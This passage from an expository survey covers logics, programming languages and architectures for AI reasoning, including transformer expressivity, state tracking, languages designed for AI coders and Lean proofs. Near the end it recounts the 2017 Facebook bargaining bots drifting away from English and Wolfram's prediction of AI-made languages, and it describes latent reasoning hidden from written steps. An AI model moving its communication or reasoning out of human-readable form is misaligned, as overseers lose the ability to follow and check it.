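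Others had also built larger working systems by then. *Scallop*, from 2021, combines neural networks with a probabilistic language related to Datalog. It answered 84.22% of questions correctly on a test that required multi-step reasoning about real images. Tensor logic has not yet been tested on a task this hard.

The reviewer's objection concerns originality, but an old idea can still make a good language. Tensor logic mainly adds the proposal to write everything, from family trees to transformers, in one short notation. Testing whether this helps would require comparing how quickly programmers build the same systems with and without it. So far, the programming has been done in Python. Shah and Zadrozny's ancestor program is written in it, and Goessmann (2026), in *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, supplies a Python library for a related approach. Domingos suggests that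 tensor logic should start as an extension of Python and gradually replace its libraries.

### Logic Tensor Networks

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2022) describes another way to make logic trainable. Its language, Real Logic, has the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and a neural network can supply the degree to which a statement is true. Fuzzy logic then combines the degrees. Suppose the networks rate Tweety a penguin to degree 0.9 and a bird to degree 0.6. One common fuzzy formula for "if a then b" is 1 − a + ab, so "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety is a bird" is true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.54 = 0.64. Training can increase this number by raising the bird degree or lowering the penguin degree. Here, raising the bird degree slightly has more than twice the effect of lowering the penguin degree by the same amount, so training mostly raises the bird degree.

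Rules can thus guide a network where labelled examples are scarce. Published demonstrations include classification, clustering and answering queries, all with simple examples. Domingos objects to the fuzzy treatment of uncertainty and says that tensor logic, under suitable restrictions, gives proper probabilities. His objection has some merit. A fair coin can't land both heads and tails on one toss, but if each outcome is true to degree 0.5, fuzzy logic makes "heads and tails" true to degree 0.25, even if "and" multiplies the two degrees instead of taking the smaller one.

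### MeTTa and Hyperon

Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", doesn't expect one kind of equation to be enough. In his Hyperon project, several methods, including logical reasoning, neural networks and an evolutionary search for programs, are meant to work on a shared store of knowledge. The store is a graph whose links can connect other links as well as items, so the system can represent a statement about a statement. Goertzel's previous system, OpenCog, represented knowledge this way in a language called Atomese. In his 2020 paper on programming languages for AGI, he proposed a successor built around rules that rewrite the graph, and the Hyperon team developed MeTTa along these lines.

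The rule for aunts could look like this in MeTTa:

(= (aunt-of $z) (match &self (, (Sister $x $y) (Parent $y $z)) $x))

The names with dollar signs are variables, and &self is the graph that holds the program. When the computer evaluates (aunt-of Leo), it searches the graph for every x and y that fit both conditions and replaces the expression with the results. It finds Mary twice, once through each parent, and Jane once.

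The rule sits in the same graph as the facts about Mary and Jane, so another rule can find it and replace it with a version that also counts the wives of uncles. LISP programs could already modify each other in this way. Goertzel's design adds labels for how certain a rule is and what types of things it applies to, and is meant to run many rewrites at once on a very large graph.

A program that can rewrite itself still needs a way to judge which changes are improvements. With 1,000 rules and ten possible edits to each, there are 10,000 single edits and about 50 million ways to edit two different rules. Judging them is the same learning problem that limited the older symbolic languages. Goertzel concedes that the right language is "very unlikely to magically produce a workable AGI system", but he argues that MeTTa would make the parts easier to build and combine.

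### Non-axiomatic logic

Wang's non-axiomatic logic is a claim about logic rather than about programming. Wang starts from the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or time. No statement in his logic is an axiom that later experience can't revise, and each one carries two numbers that summarise the evidence. If w is the number of relevant cases and w⁺ the number of positive ones, they are

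frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

where k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose a system has seen ten birds and eight of them flew. "Birds fly" then has a frequency of 8/10 = 0.8 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After 1,000 birds, of which 800 flew, the frequency would still be 0.8, but the confidence would be 0.999.

New evidence changes both numbers. If the first system learns of five more birds and only one of them flew, its total becomes nine out of fifteen. The frequency drops to 0.6, but the confidence rises to 15/16, or 0.94, because the system has more evidence.

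Conclusions are less certain than the statements behind them. In a deduction, the conclusion's frequency is the product of the two statements' frequencies, and its confidence is the product of both frequencies and both confidences. From "penguins are birds", with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and the original "birds fly", the system concludes that penguins fly with frequency 0.8 and confidence of about 0.65. If it also has observations of twenty penguins, none of which flew, it has a direct statement with frequency 0 and confidence 0.95. It uses the statement with the higher confidence, so it drops the wrong conclusion without a hand-written rule for exceptions.

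Ordinary statistics can also distinguish eight cases out of ten from 800 out of 1,000, by giving a wider range of likely values for the first. Wang's version is simpler to calculate and doesn't require a starting probability for everything. But somebody or something has to decide what counts as a bird or as flying before the cases can be counted. His logic works on concepts like these and has to get them from perception or language.

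### What the newest agents run on

In practice, LLMs now do much of this work of perception and language. OmegaClaw, an agent from 2026, combines a language model with symbolic methods from the Hyperon project. Its maker's account of its abilities is anecdotal, and an ordinary LLM still conducts its dialogue. A sensible answer from such an agent doesn't show whether the symbolic part contributed anything. Testing that would require running the same LLM on the same tasks with and without the symbolic part.

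SingularityNET, the organisation that Goertzel founded, has published careful comparisons of another agent. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested how much the harness, the software around a model, affects the model's results. One of the tests was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it completes them compared with people. The agent used OpenAI's Codex software and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

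MeTTa played no part in these experiments. Rodionov mentions it once, as an example of a symbolic reasoning tool that a future agent might have. He changed the general agent by replacing one sentence of its English instructions with two, which told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure. A simple script then prompted it to continue. This raised its average score on 25 public games by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the effort setting. An agent with extra procedures for these games did better still, scoring 97.9% with the strongest model, compared with 91.0% for the general agent.

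Changing the model made a larger difference. At the same effort setting, the unmodified agent scored 50.5% with GPT-5.5 and 70.8% with GPT-5.6-sol. The better procedures also used more computation, and the experiments can't separate the effect of the procedures from that of the extra computation. But they show that explicit procedures can still help a strong LLM, which is part of what neurosymbolic researchers have long argued. English and ordinary scripts were enough to express the procedures in these experiments.

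### How small the tests of tensor logic are

In the largest test of tensor logic, the system learned 14,541 embeddings of 256 numbers each, about 3.7 million numbers in total. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has roughly 150,000 times as many weights. The tensor logic system learned from 272,115 facts, each already divided into two entities and a relation, whereas an LLM learns from raw text.

Each training run on the collection of general facts took about an hour on one GPU, so much larger tests should be feasible. The obvious next test would use family trees again, but with learned embeddings and without specifying which relations to combine. The system could be trained on chains of two or three generations and then tested on chains of seventy. Datalog's two rules handle chains of that length exactly, and tensor logic is appealing because a trained system might do so too.

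## Can today's networks represent and learn any procedure?

To pass the test of seventy generations, a network must be able to represent the procedure and must learn it during training. Theorists now know a great deal about which procedures a transformer can represent but much less about which ones it learns, so most evidence on learning comes from experiments.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

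A transformer processes all the pieces of its input in parallel, and each layer mixes information between them once, in a step called attention. An LLM usually has between a few dozen and a little over a hundred layers, and this number doesn't change with the length of the input. A longer input therefore requires more parallel arithmetic, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. Each pass through the layers produces one new piece of text.

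In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it, however long the input is. With enough processors, the time needed to solve it therefore doesn't grow with the input's length. Each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or "majority", which gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. TC⁰ includes a lot of arithmetic, such as multiplying two long numbers.

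The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Majority gates are necessary because attention averages numbers from many positions. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the numbers in the network gain a few bits each time the input doubles in length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit remains even with far more precision than is practical. With a fixed number of bits, one pass can do even less. It can't compute a majority for inputs of every length, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

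### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. If the swaps are between positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 3, the order changes like this:

ABCDE → CBADE → CBEDA → CEBDA

Cup A ends up in fifth place. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, it would have ended up in second place.

With only two cups, the order of the swaps wouldn't matter. The cups would be reversed only after an odd number of swaps, and a TC⁰ circuit can count swaps in parallel. Similar but more complicated shortcuts exist for three or four cups. Nobody has found one for five cups, which have 120 possible orders. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs but whose number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's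 length.

Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps in one pass. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Olmo Hybrid* that code that swaps the values of variables poses the same problem. But no one has proved that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

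The words "for every n" also matter. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pair the results, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds, and a million twenty. If each round needed four layers, a network with 80 layers and the right weights could track a million swaps in one pass. When a trained transformer loses track after a few hundred swaps, the limit on depth is probably not the reason.

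### What written steps add

Tracking the cups becomes easy if the model writes down the new order after each swap. For each swap, it only has to look at the last order and the next swap, exchange two letters, and write the result. These written orders are a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer.

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input:

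| Written steps | Number for an input of 1,000 symbols | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | about 1,000 | also five cups, and anything else a finite automaton can do |
| Polynomial | a million, if the number grows as the square | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are few possible chains. If each step is a 0 or a 1, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains, and a wide circuit can check all of them at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) had not ruled out a slightly larger class of problems for this case, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter limit.

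A longer chain of thought gives the model more sequential steps. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. A linear number of steps is therefore enough for the five-cups problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result for polynomial chains in two directions. Each pass of a transformer takes polynomial time on an ordinary computer, so a polynomial number of passes does too. The model therefore can't solve any problem that an ordinary computer can't solve in polynomial time. In the other direction, the model can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

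The transformer doesn't store the tape, so it has to work out which symbol the machine is reading. Suppose the machine has moved right, right and left. These moves add up to one square to the right of where it started. It was last on that square for its second step, so the current symbol is whatever it wrote then. Attention can both add up the moves and find the most recent visit to the current square. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces the basic method to a 2021 proof by Jorge Pérez and his colleagues.

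Imitating a Turing machine can be very slow, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach each item of data. An ordinary computer can sort 1,000 items in roughly 10,000 steps, while a Turing machine following the same method might need around 10 million. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that a transformer can imitate the ordinary computer directly. The number of tokens it writes for each of the computer's steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, or with the square of the logarithm if the program multiplies. Their proofs need one of three things: a network that gets somewhat wider for larger problems, steps made of numbers instead of words, or an extra recurrent layer, which carries a memory from one token to the next.

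### What the proofs of Turing completeness assume

A transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can if its chain of thought can be as long as necessary and it can look back at everything it has written. Real models have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can use at once, such as 256,000 tokens.

The numbers in the network must also become more precise as the text grows, or the network will be unable to tell some positions and counts apart. The required precision grows slowly, but a common 16-bit format already rounds 257 to 256. A network can delay the problem by spreading a count over several numbers. But any real transformer has a fixed window and fixed precision, so it is a finite machine, like every real computer.

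Earlier proofs also relied on an unrealistic form of attention, in which a position takes information only from the best match, or equally from several tied matches. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every available position some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax by showing that a transformer can imitate a machine that has counters instead of a tape. The method works for arbitrary inputs only if the network also gets information about the distance between positions. Without it, the network can't even recognise palindromes.

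### Loops, recurrent memory and hybrids

A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so it can take more sequential steps for longer inputs. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that a logarithmic number of loops is enough for any finite automaton, and therefore for the five cups. That many loops can also determine whether two points in a network of links are connected. Each round of combining links can double the distance covered, so a line of seventy generations would take seven rounds. The same number of written steps would achieve much less, because each step adds only one token while a loop updates every position. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this advantage for a logarithmic number of steps.

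State-space models read text in order and update a memory of fixed size at every token. That seems ideal for tracking cups, but Merrill and colleagues explain that early versions, such as S4 and Mamba, are confined to TC⁰ as well. Their updates are too simple to exchange two stored numbers on demand. A related design called Gated DeltaNet comes closer. The original version can apply the first of these tables to a pair of numbers, and doubling one term in its formula produces the second:

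[½ ½; ½ ½] turns (3, 7) into (5, 5)

[0 1; 1 0] turns (3, 7) into (7, 3)

A memory of five numbers can track five cups through any number of swaps if its updates swap the numbers, because swapping preserves which number is which. Averaging the numbers loses that information.

A fixed memory is a disadvantage when the model has to look something up in a long list. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to report one entry from a list of 0s and 1s. With 128 entries, a transformer was nearly perfect, while the pure Gated DeltaNet model was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then combined the two tasks. Five variables pointed to entries in a list, the program swapped the variables repeatedly, and the model had to report the entry that one of them pointed to at the end. A hybrid with both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers stayed essentially perfect up to 128 swaps,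 while both pure models got worse. Without the doubled term, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57%.

The same researchers trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights and compared it with Olmo 3, a very similar transformer. The hybrid reached the same score on a test of general knowledge with 49% fewer training tokens. This is good evidence that architecture affects how much data a model needs to learn. Whether the hybrid needed less data because it tracks variables better is less clear, and Merrill and colleagues say that this link needs explaining.

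### What networks learn in practice

A direct test of learning is to train a network on short examples and then give it longer ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) does this with networks that track the values of variables in a program. In the simplest version, each variable keeps its initial value. In others, the program replaces values with new constants, adds to the current values, or swaps variables. The researchers trained networks with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

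Transformers learned the two simplest versions of the task at the training lengths. With a common method of encoding positions, they kept working up to about ten times the training length. Without it, they got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. They never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. The Gated DeltaNet models were perfect up to 64,000 changes on everything except swaps. They learned swaps at the training lengths, but the original model failed on longer sequences, and the model with the doubled term failed beyond roughly ten times the training length. In theory, the model with the doubled term can represent swap sequences of any length, so its failure was a failure of learning.

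The success of the original Gated DeltaNet at adding was a surprise, because an earlier proof had implied that it couldn't even distinguish odd from even numbers of steps. That proof assumed exact arithmetic. The benchmark's authors found a case in which rounding helps:

(0.12, 0.15) → (0.11, 0.16) → (0.12, 0.15)

Each arrow multiplies the pair by the table [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64] and rounds every product to two decimal places. The result alternates forever, which is enough to tell odd from even. In exact arithmetic, the pair would stop changing after the first step. The example shows that limited precision can sometimes add an ability, but not that trained networks use this trick.

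Models trained on ordinary text did worse than the specially trained ones. The 7-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid had to choose the final values from five options, and on swaps they did no better than guessing at any length. Small models were nearly perfect on the simplest version when the text described "magic numbers", but close to guessing when it described the same changes to spreadsheet cells. A model that had learned the general procedure wouldn't depend so much on the wording.

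Current frontier models still fail on long inputs. In the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna, had to give the final values themselves. All four did well when the program only set variables to constants. On adding and swapping, their accuracy fell to the level of guessing somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Ordinary code can pose the same difficulty, since the final results of many everyday Python functions in the study also depended on nearly every step.

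Even a model that knows the procedure needs to be extremely reliable. If it gets each written step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. Most people would also make a mistake in 10,000 swaps, even with pen and paper.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, for the procedures their method covers, an idealised form of training that favours simple networks finds a transformer that works on inputs of any length. The training examples must be long enough and include the intermediate steps. But the proof doesn't establish how long the examples must be, and real training, which adjusts weights little by little, may produce a different network.

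### Running code instead

An LLM doesn't have to carry out every step itself. It can write a program and have an ordinary computer run it. For the cups, one line of Python is enough:

for i, j in swaps: cups[i], cups[j] = cups[j], cups[i]

The line is the same for ten swaps or 64,000, and a laptop runs the longer case in a fraction of a second without error. The model has to get only a few dozen symbols right, instead of tens of thousands of steps. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems of this kind, such as PaL and Program of Thoughts, which return the program's result as the answer. It reports significant gains on mathematical, financial and symbolic tasks.

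Code solves only part of the problem. Someone or something still has to turn the text into a list of swaps, which is easy when every sentence has the same form but much harder in a story where "she put it back where the red one had been". The model also has to identify when a program would help and choose the right one. Some procedures are impractical even in Python because they take exponentially many steps.

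### More steps, a new architecture or a new logic?

A single pass is limited by its small number of sequential steps, and a new logic wouldn't remove that limit. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal argue that any network designed for massively parallel training will probably face similar restrictions. Tensor logic is limited in the same way, because a fixed list of its equations, evaluated once, has a fixed depth. The program that found the biblical ancestors succeeded by repeating a multiplication for 74 rounds.

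More steps are enough to overcome the limit in principle, and programs in existing languages can run those steps accurately and with little compute. The case for a new architecture is that it may learn procedures better. In one test, Gated DeltaNet learned rules that held for sequences 250 times longer than its training examples, compared with about ten times longer at best for transformers. But none of the architectures tested learned swaps for every length, including those that can represent them. Better training might close this gap between what networks can represent and what they learn, without another change of architecture. Until the gap closes, it matters most for procedures that neither a person nor the model can write down as a program, because the network then has to learn and carry out the steps itself.

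## Do capable AI systems need, or make, a language of their own?

AI agents already write and run their own programs, so researchers can measure how much the choice of programming language affects the agents. They can force an agent to work in an awkward language, or give it one designed for AI and compare its results with those it gets in Python. It is harder to find out whether models also develop a language inside the network, where everything is a list of numbers.

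### Eighty problems in four obscure languages

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents, each an LLM combined with software for editing files and running programs. The agents had to solve 80 short problems, such as sorting numbers, in each of four languages that hardly anyone uses for real work. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like plays. Befunge-98 programs are grids of instructions that the computer can move through in several directions. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands. Four move along a row of cells or change the number in a cell by 1, and the rest handle input, output and loops.

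The agents could run their programs as often as they liked, but they had only three submissions per problem. A problem counted as solved if one submission passed all six hidden tests. The numbers solved out of 80 were:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
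| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Models solve nearly all of these problems when they can answer in Python or JavaScript, so the difficulty came mainly from the languages. On a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects, the same six agents scored within seven percentage points of one another.

The two strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 themselves. A Brainfuck program that prints the letter A, whose code is 65, could look like this:

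++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.

The loop in square brackets adds 8 to the second cell eight times. One more plus sign makes 65, and the full stop prints the letter. In a longer program it is easy to lose track of which cell holds what, so the agents wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. For example, the Python expression `"+" * 65 + "."` produces a Brainfuck program that prints the letter A. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed them all.

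When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98. The generators didn't have to be in Python. With JavaScript generators, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77, and with Rust generators they solved 55 and 79, respectively.

A written description of the method barely helped the weaker agents. A small library of Python functions, with no solved problems, raised Sonnet 4.6's score on Brainfuck from 12 to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. The functions handled tasks such as reserving a cell or printing a number in decimal, which gave the agents a vocabulary for thinking about Brainfuck in larger units. The strongest agents built such vocabularies without help and reused them on later problems. In this limited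 sense, AI systems do make languages, as human programmers do when they write a library.

These results support Domingos's view that a good notation makes hard things easier. But the better notation was an ordinary programming language that the agents already knew well. The results don't rule out a language that would improve on Python as much as Python improves on Brainfuck. They also can't show how the agents would handle a completely new language, because all four languages in the experiment have been public for years and probably appear in the training data.

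### Languages designed for AI programmers

Since 2025, developers have tried to make better languages for AI to write in. Most are meant for ordinary software, unlike MeTTa, which is designed to store an AI system's knowledge.

Some make the code more explicit. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that many existing languages let people leave out types, such as "whole number" or "list of names", because typing is laborious. An LLM writes quickly, and explicit types give it more information when it later has to change the code. Alasdair Allan's *Vera* (2026) goes much further. Every function needs a contract that states what it requires, what it guarantees and what effects it has. For example, a function that divides one whole number by another has this requirement:

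requires(@Int.1 != 0)

Vera has no variable names, because Allan thinks LLMs often mix them up. @Int.0 is the most recent whole number and @Int.1 is the one before it, so with the inputs 2 and 10 the function divides 10 by 2 and gives 5. The requirement forbids division by zero. The compiler, which turns the code into a program, tries to prove that no call breaks this rule. When Vera can't prove a rule, it adds a check that runs with the program. Effects are whatever a function does besides calculating. A function that contacts a website or another LLM has to declare that effect, and every function that calls it has to declare the effect too.

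*Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses declared effects to manage an agent's actions. Suppose an agent needs to look up the weather in three cities. If the declared effects show that the requests don't affect one another, the user can approve all three at once and the system can send them at the same time. Ordinary Python code doesn't declare its effects, which makes joint approval and simultaneous requests hard to add.

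Other designers try to save tokens. The documentation for *ilo* (2026) compares a short Python function, which adds tax to the cost of an order, with a version that fits on one line. The second half of that line does the calculation:

s=*p q;t=*s r;+s t

Here s is the price times the quantity, t is s times the tax rate, and the last part adds s and t. The documentation counts 30 tokens for the Python function, and 10 tokens and 20 characters for the whole ilo line. But that line has 36 characters, so the token count may also be too low. Shorter code doesn't always use fewer tokens, because models often have a single token for a common English word. *Beyond Human-Readable* (2026) cites an observation that the word "function" can take fewer tokens than Rust's abbreviation "fn". *Token Sugar* (2025) shortens code more systematically, by replacing 799 common Python patterns with shorthand. This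 reduced the number of tokens by up to 15.1%, and by more than 22% when combined with another method. The models had to learn the shorthand first, but software can convert existing Python into it, so there is no shortage of training text.

### How much does familiarity matter?

A lack of training text is a serious problem for most new languages. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota tested four models on Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages whose first stable versions came out in 2024. On average, the models solved 9% of the problems in these languages, compared with 79% in Python and Java and 62% in five less common languages. On the hardest problems, no model solved much more than 1% in Gleam or MoonBit. Most of the failed programs had syntax errors.

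Further training on 14 to 28 million tokens, combined with a technique for preserving the model's ability to follow instructions, raised the score on the hardest problems to over 25%. The original test was also unusually difficult, because it used older models, such as GPT-4o, which had to answer without running their code. Simon Willison (2026) had a better experience with a new language called NanoLang. Claude's first attempt at a program failed, but it succeeded once it could read NanoLang's examples and the compiler's error messages.

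Even when agents can use an unfamiliar language, they may need more tokens to do so. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Accuracy was similar in most cases, but OCaml took 28% to 69% more tokens than Python after adjusting for the difficulty of each problem. One model, Qwen, typically needed six turns to reach its first correct solution in OCaml, compared with one in Python.

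OCaml has the strict types that many designers of AI languages want, but public code collections contain far less OCaml than Python. This difference probably explains part of OCaml's higher token use, but not all of it. Another model, GLM, used 34% more tokens in Java than in Python, even though one collection contains about as much Java as Python.

Wu and colleagues also found that most of the tokens went to reasoning and revision, which limits how many shorter code can save. If an agent uses 3,000 tokens to produce a 300-token program, a language that shortens the program by two thirds saves 200 tokens, or about 7% of the total. An increase in token use like OCaml's would add between 840 and 2,070 tokens.

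Allan's own comparison is the best evidence that a language for AI can overcome this disadvantage. On a set of 50 problems, Kimi K2.5 scored 100% in Vera, 86% in Python and 91% in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. This is striking because Kimi was the weakest agent on the obscure languages and had probably seen almost no Vera code in training. But it was the result most favourable to Vera among six models, and the strongest models averaged 93% in both Vera and Python. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance can easily move a score on 50 problems by five points.

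The evidence for Zero, a language from the software company Vercel, is weaker still. *Vercel Labs Builds a Programming Language Designed for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a large program rewritten in Zero passed 98.7% of its tests after about 22 hours, but nobody has independently verified this, and the report gives no comparable result for another language. A fairer test would use a model trained on equal amounts of code in the old and new languages. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether the new designs are better or whether good instructions and error messages explain the promising results.

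### Lean and the proofs of 2026

The proof assistant Lean is an older language that has become very useful to AI, though its developers made it for people. It has a strict grammar for mathematical statements and proofs:

theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b

The line introduces two natural numbers, states that a + b = b + a, and gives a proof after the sign :=, here by citing a theorem from Lean's library. If an LLM cites the wrong theorem, Lean rejects the line, even if the model's explanation in English is convincing.

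The value of such checks became clear in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, all with Lean proofs. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed to prove that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in a finite time, and included both a written proof and a Lean version. In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

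According to OpenAI, a version of its Astra model found the arguments behind the August results, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Lean was therefore a language for checking the mathematics, and the model apparently didn't need it to make the discoveries. Lean's rules come from type theory, which logicians developed mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, so Lean doesn't rely on a new logic either.

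A program can provably meet its stated requirement and still not do what the user wanted. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list, but the stated requirement is only that "the items in the output are in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. Stanford's VeriBench, a set of 884 tasks in translating Python into Lean, therefore tests whether the theorems cover what the program should do as well as whether the file compiles.

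*Djinnlang* (2026) addresses part of this problem. The programmer writes only a specification, and an LLM inside the compiler writes the code and the proofs. The specification must be provably unambiguous. For a sorting program, requiring the output to be in order is not enough, because many outputs would qualify. Requiring it also to contain exactly the same items as the input leaves only one. The method works but is still expensive, and an unambiguous specification can fail to describe what the programmer wanted.

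### The Facebook bots and Wolfram's prediction

In the summer of 2017, news stories claimed that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. The bots came from a bargaining experiment that Mike Lewis and his colleagues had already described in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Two agents had to divide some books, hats and balls, and each had access only to its own values for the items. The researchers trained the agents first on negotiations between people, then on negotiations with each other. The second stage rewarded good deals but not good English. When it changed both agents at once, they began to produce messages such as "balls have zero to me to me to me".

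The researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they kept one agent fixed while the other practised with it. Because the fixed agent still used ordinary English, the learning agent had to stay comprehensible to it. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, pointed out that changing an experiment like this was not the same as shutting down an AI. The repeated words may have carried some information, but the bots had no known grammar and no way to discuss anything beyond the items. The experiment shows that AI systems can drift away from English if their training rewards only results.

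In *How Should We Talk to AIs?* (2015), Stephen Wolfram predicted that AI systems communicating in English would gradually move away from it. His company had trained a network to recognise about 10,000 kinds of objects that have everyday names, and internally the network also made many useful distinctions that have no names. Wolfram expects AI systems to find more and more such concepts and to need a way to refer to them. He says they couldn't simply exchange their internal numbers, because systems with different experience represent the same things differently.

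Stephen Wolfram proposes the Wolfram Language, which he has developed since the 1980s, as a common language for people and AI. It has commands for large pieces of work, such as FindShortestTour, and built-in knowledge about things like cities and films. New terms can come with definitions or examples. A request written in it has an exact meaning, and a computer can carry it out, while a complicated request in English soon resembles a legal contract. If AI systems made up their own language instead, Wolfram thinks people would be unable to understand it. He admits that he may favor the Wolfram Language because it is the tool he already has.

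Wolfram's point about exactness still holds, and it is the reason for *Djinnlang*'s strict specifications. But LLMs have become far better at understanding English since 2015, and they can turn a request into Python when the request has to be exact. Identical copies of a model share internal representations, so his argument against exchanging numbers doesn't apply to them.

### Reasoning without words

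An LLM can also reason without words. Writing out steps lets a transformer do more work in sequence, but each step has to pass through a token. Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps as internal numbers.

In December 2024, Shibo Hao and his colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary LLM computes a list of numbers and uses it to choose the next token. Coconut instead feeds the list directly into the next pass, which can preserve much more information. GPT-2, the small model they used, has about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 16 bits. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold 12,288 bits, though the model may use only a fraction of them. Training starts with written reasoning steps and gradually replaces them with these lists.

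Coconut did best on a puzzle that required finding a route through a network of made-up categories. It got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for written steps, and used about 14 tokens instead of 49. On school mathematics it got 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) later found that disturbing Coconut's latent steps had little effect on its answers, while disturbing written steps had a large effect. Coconut also relied on accidental patterns in the test questions. Some of its success may therefore come from its training or from shortcuts, rather than from reasoning in the latent steps.

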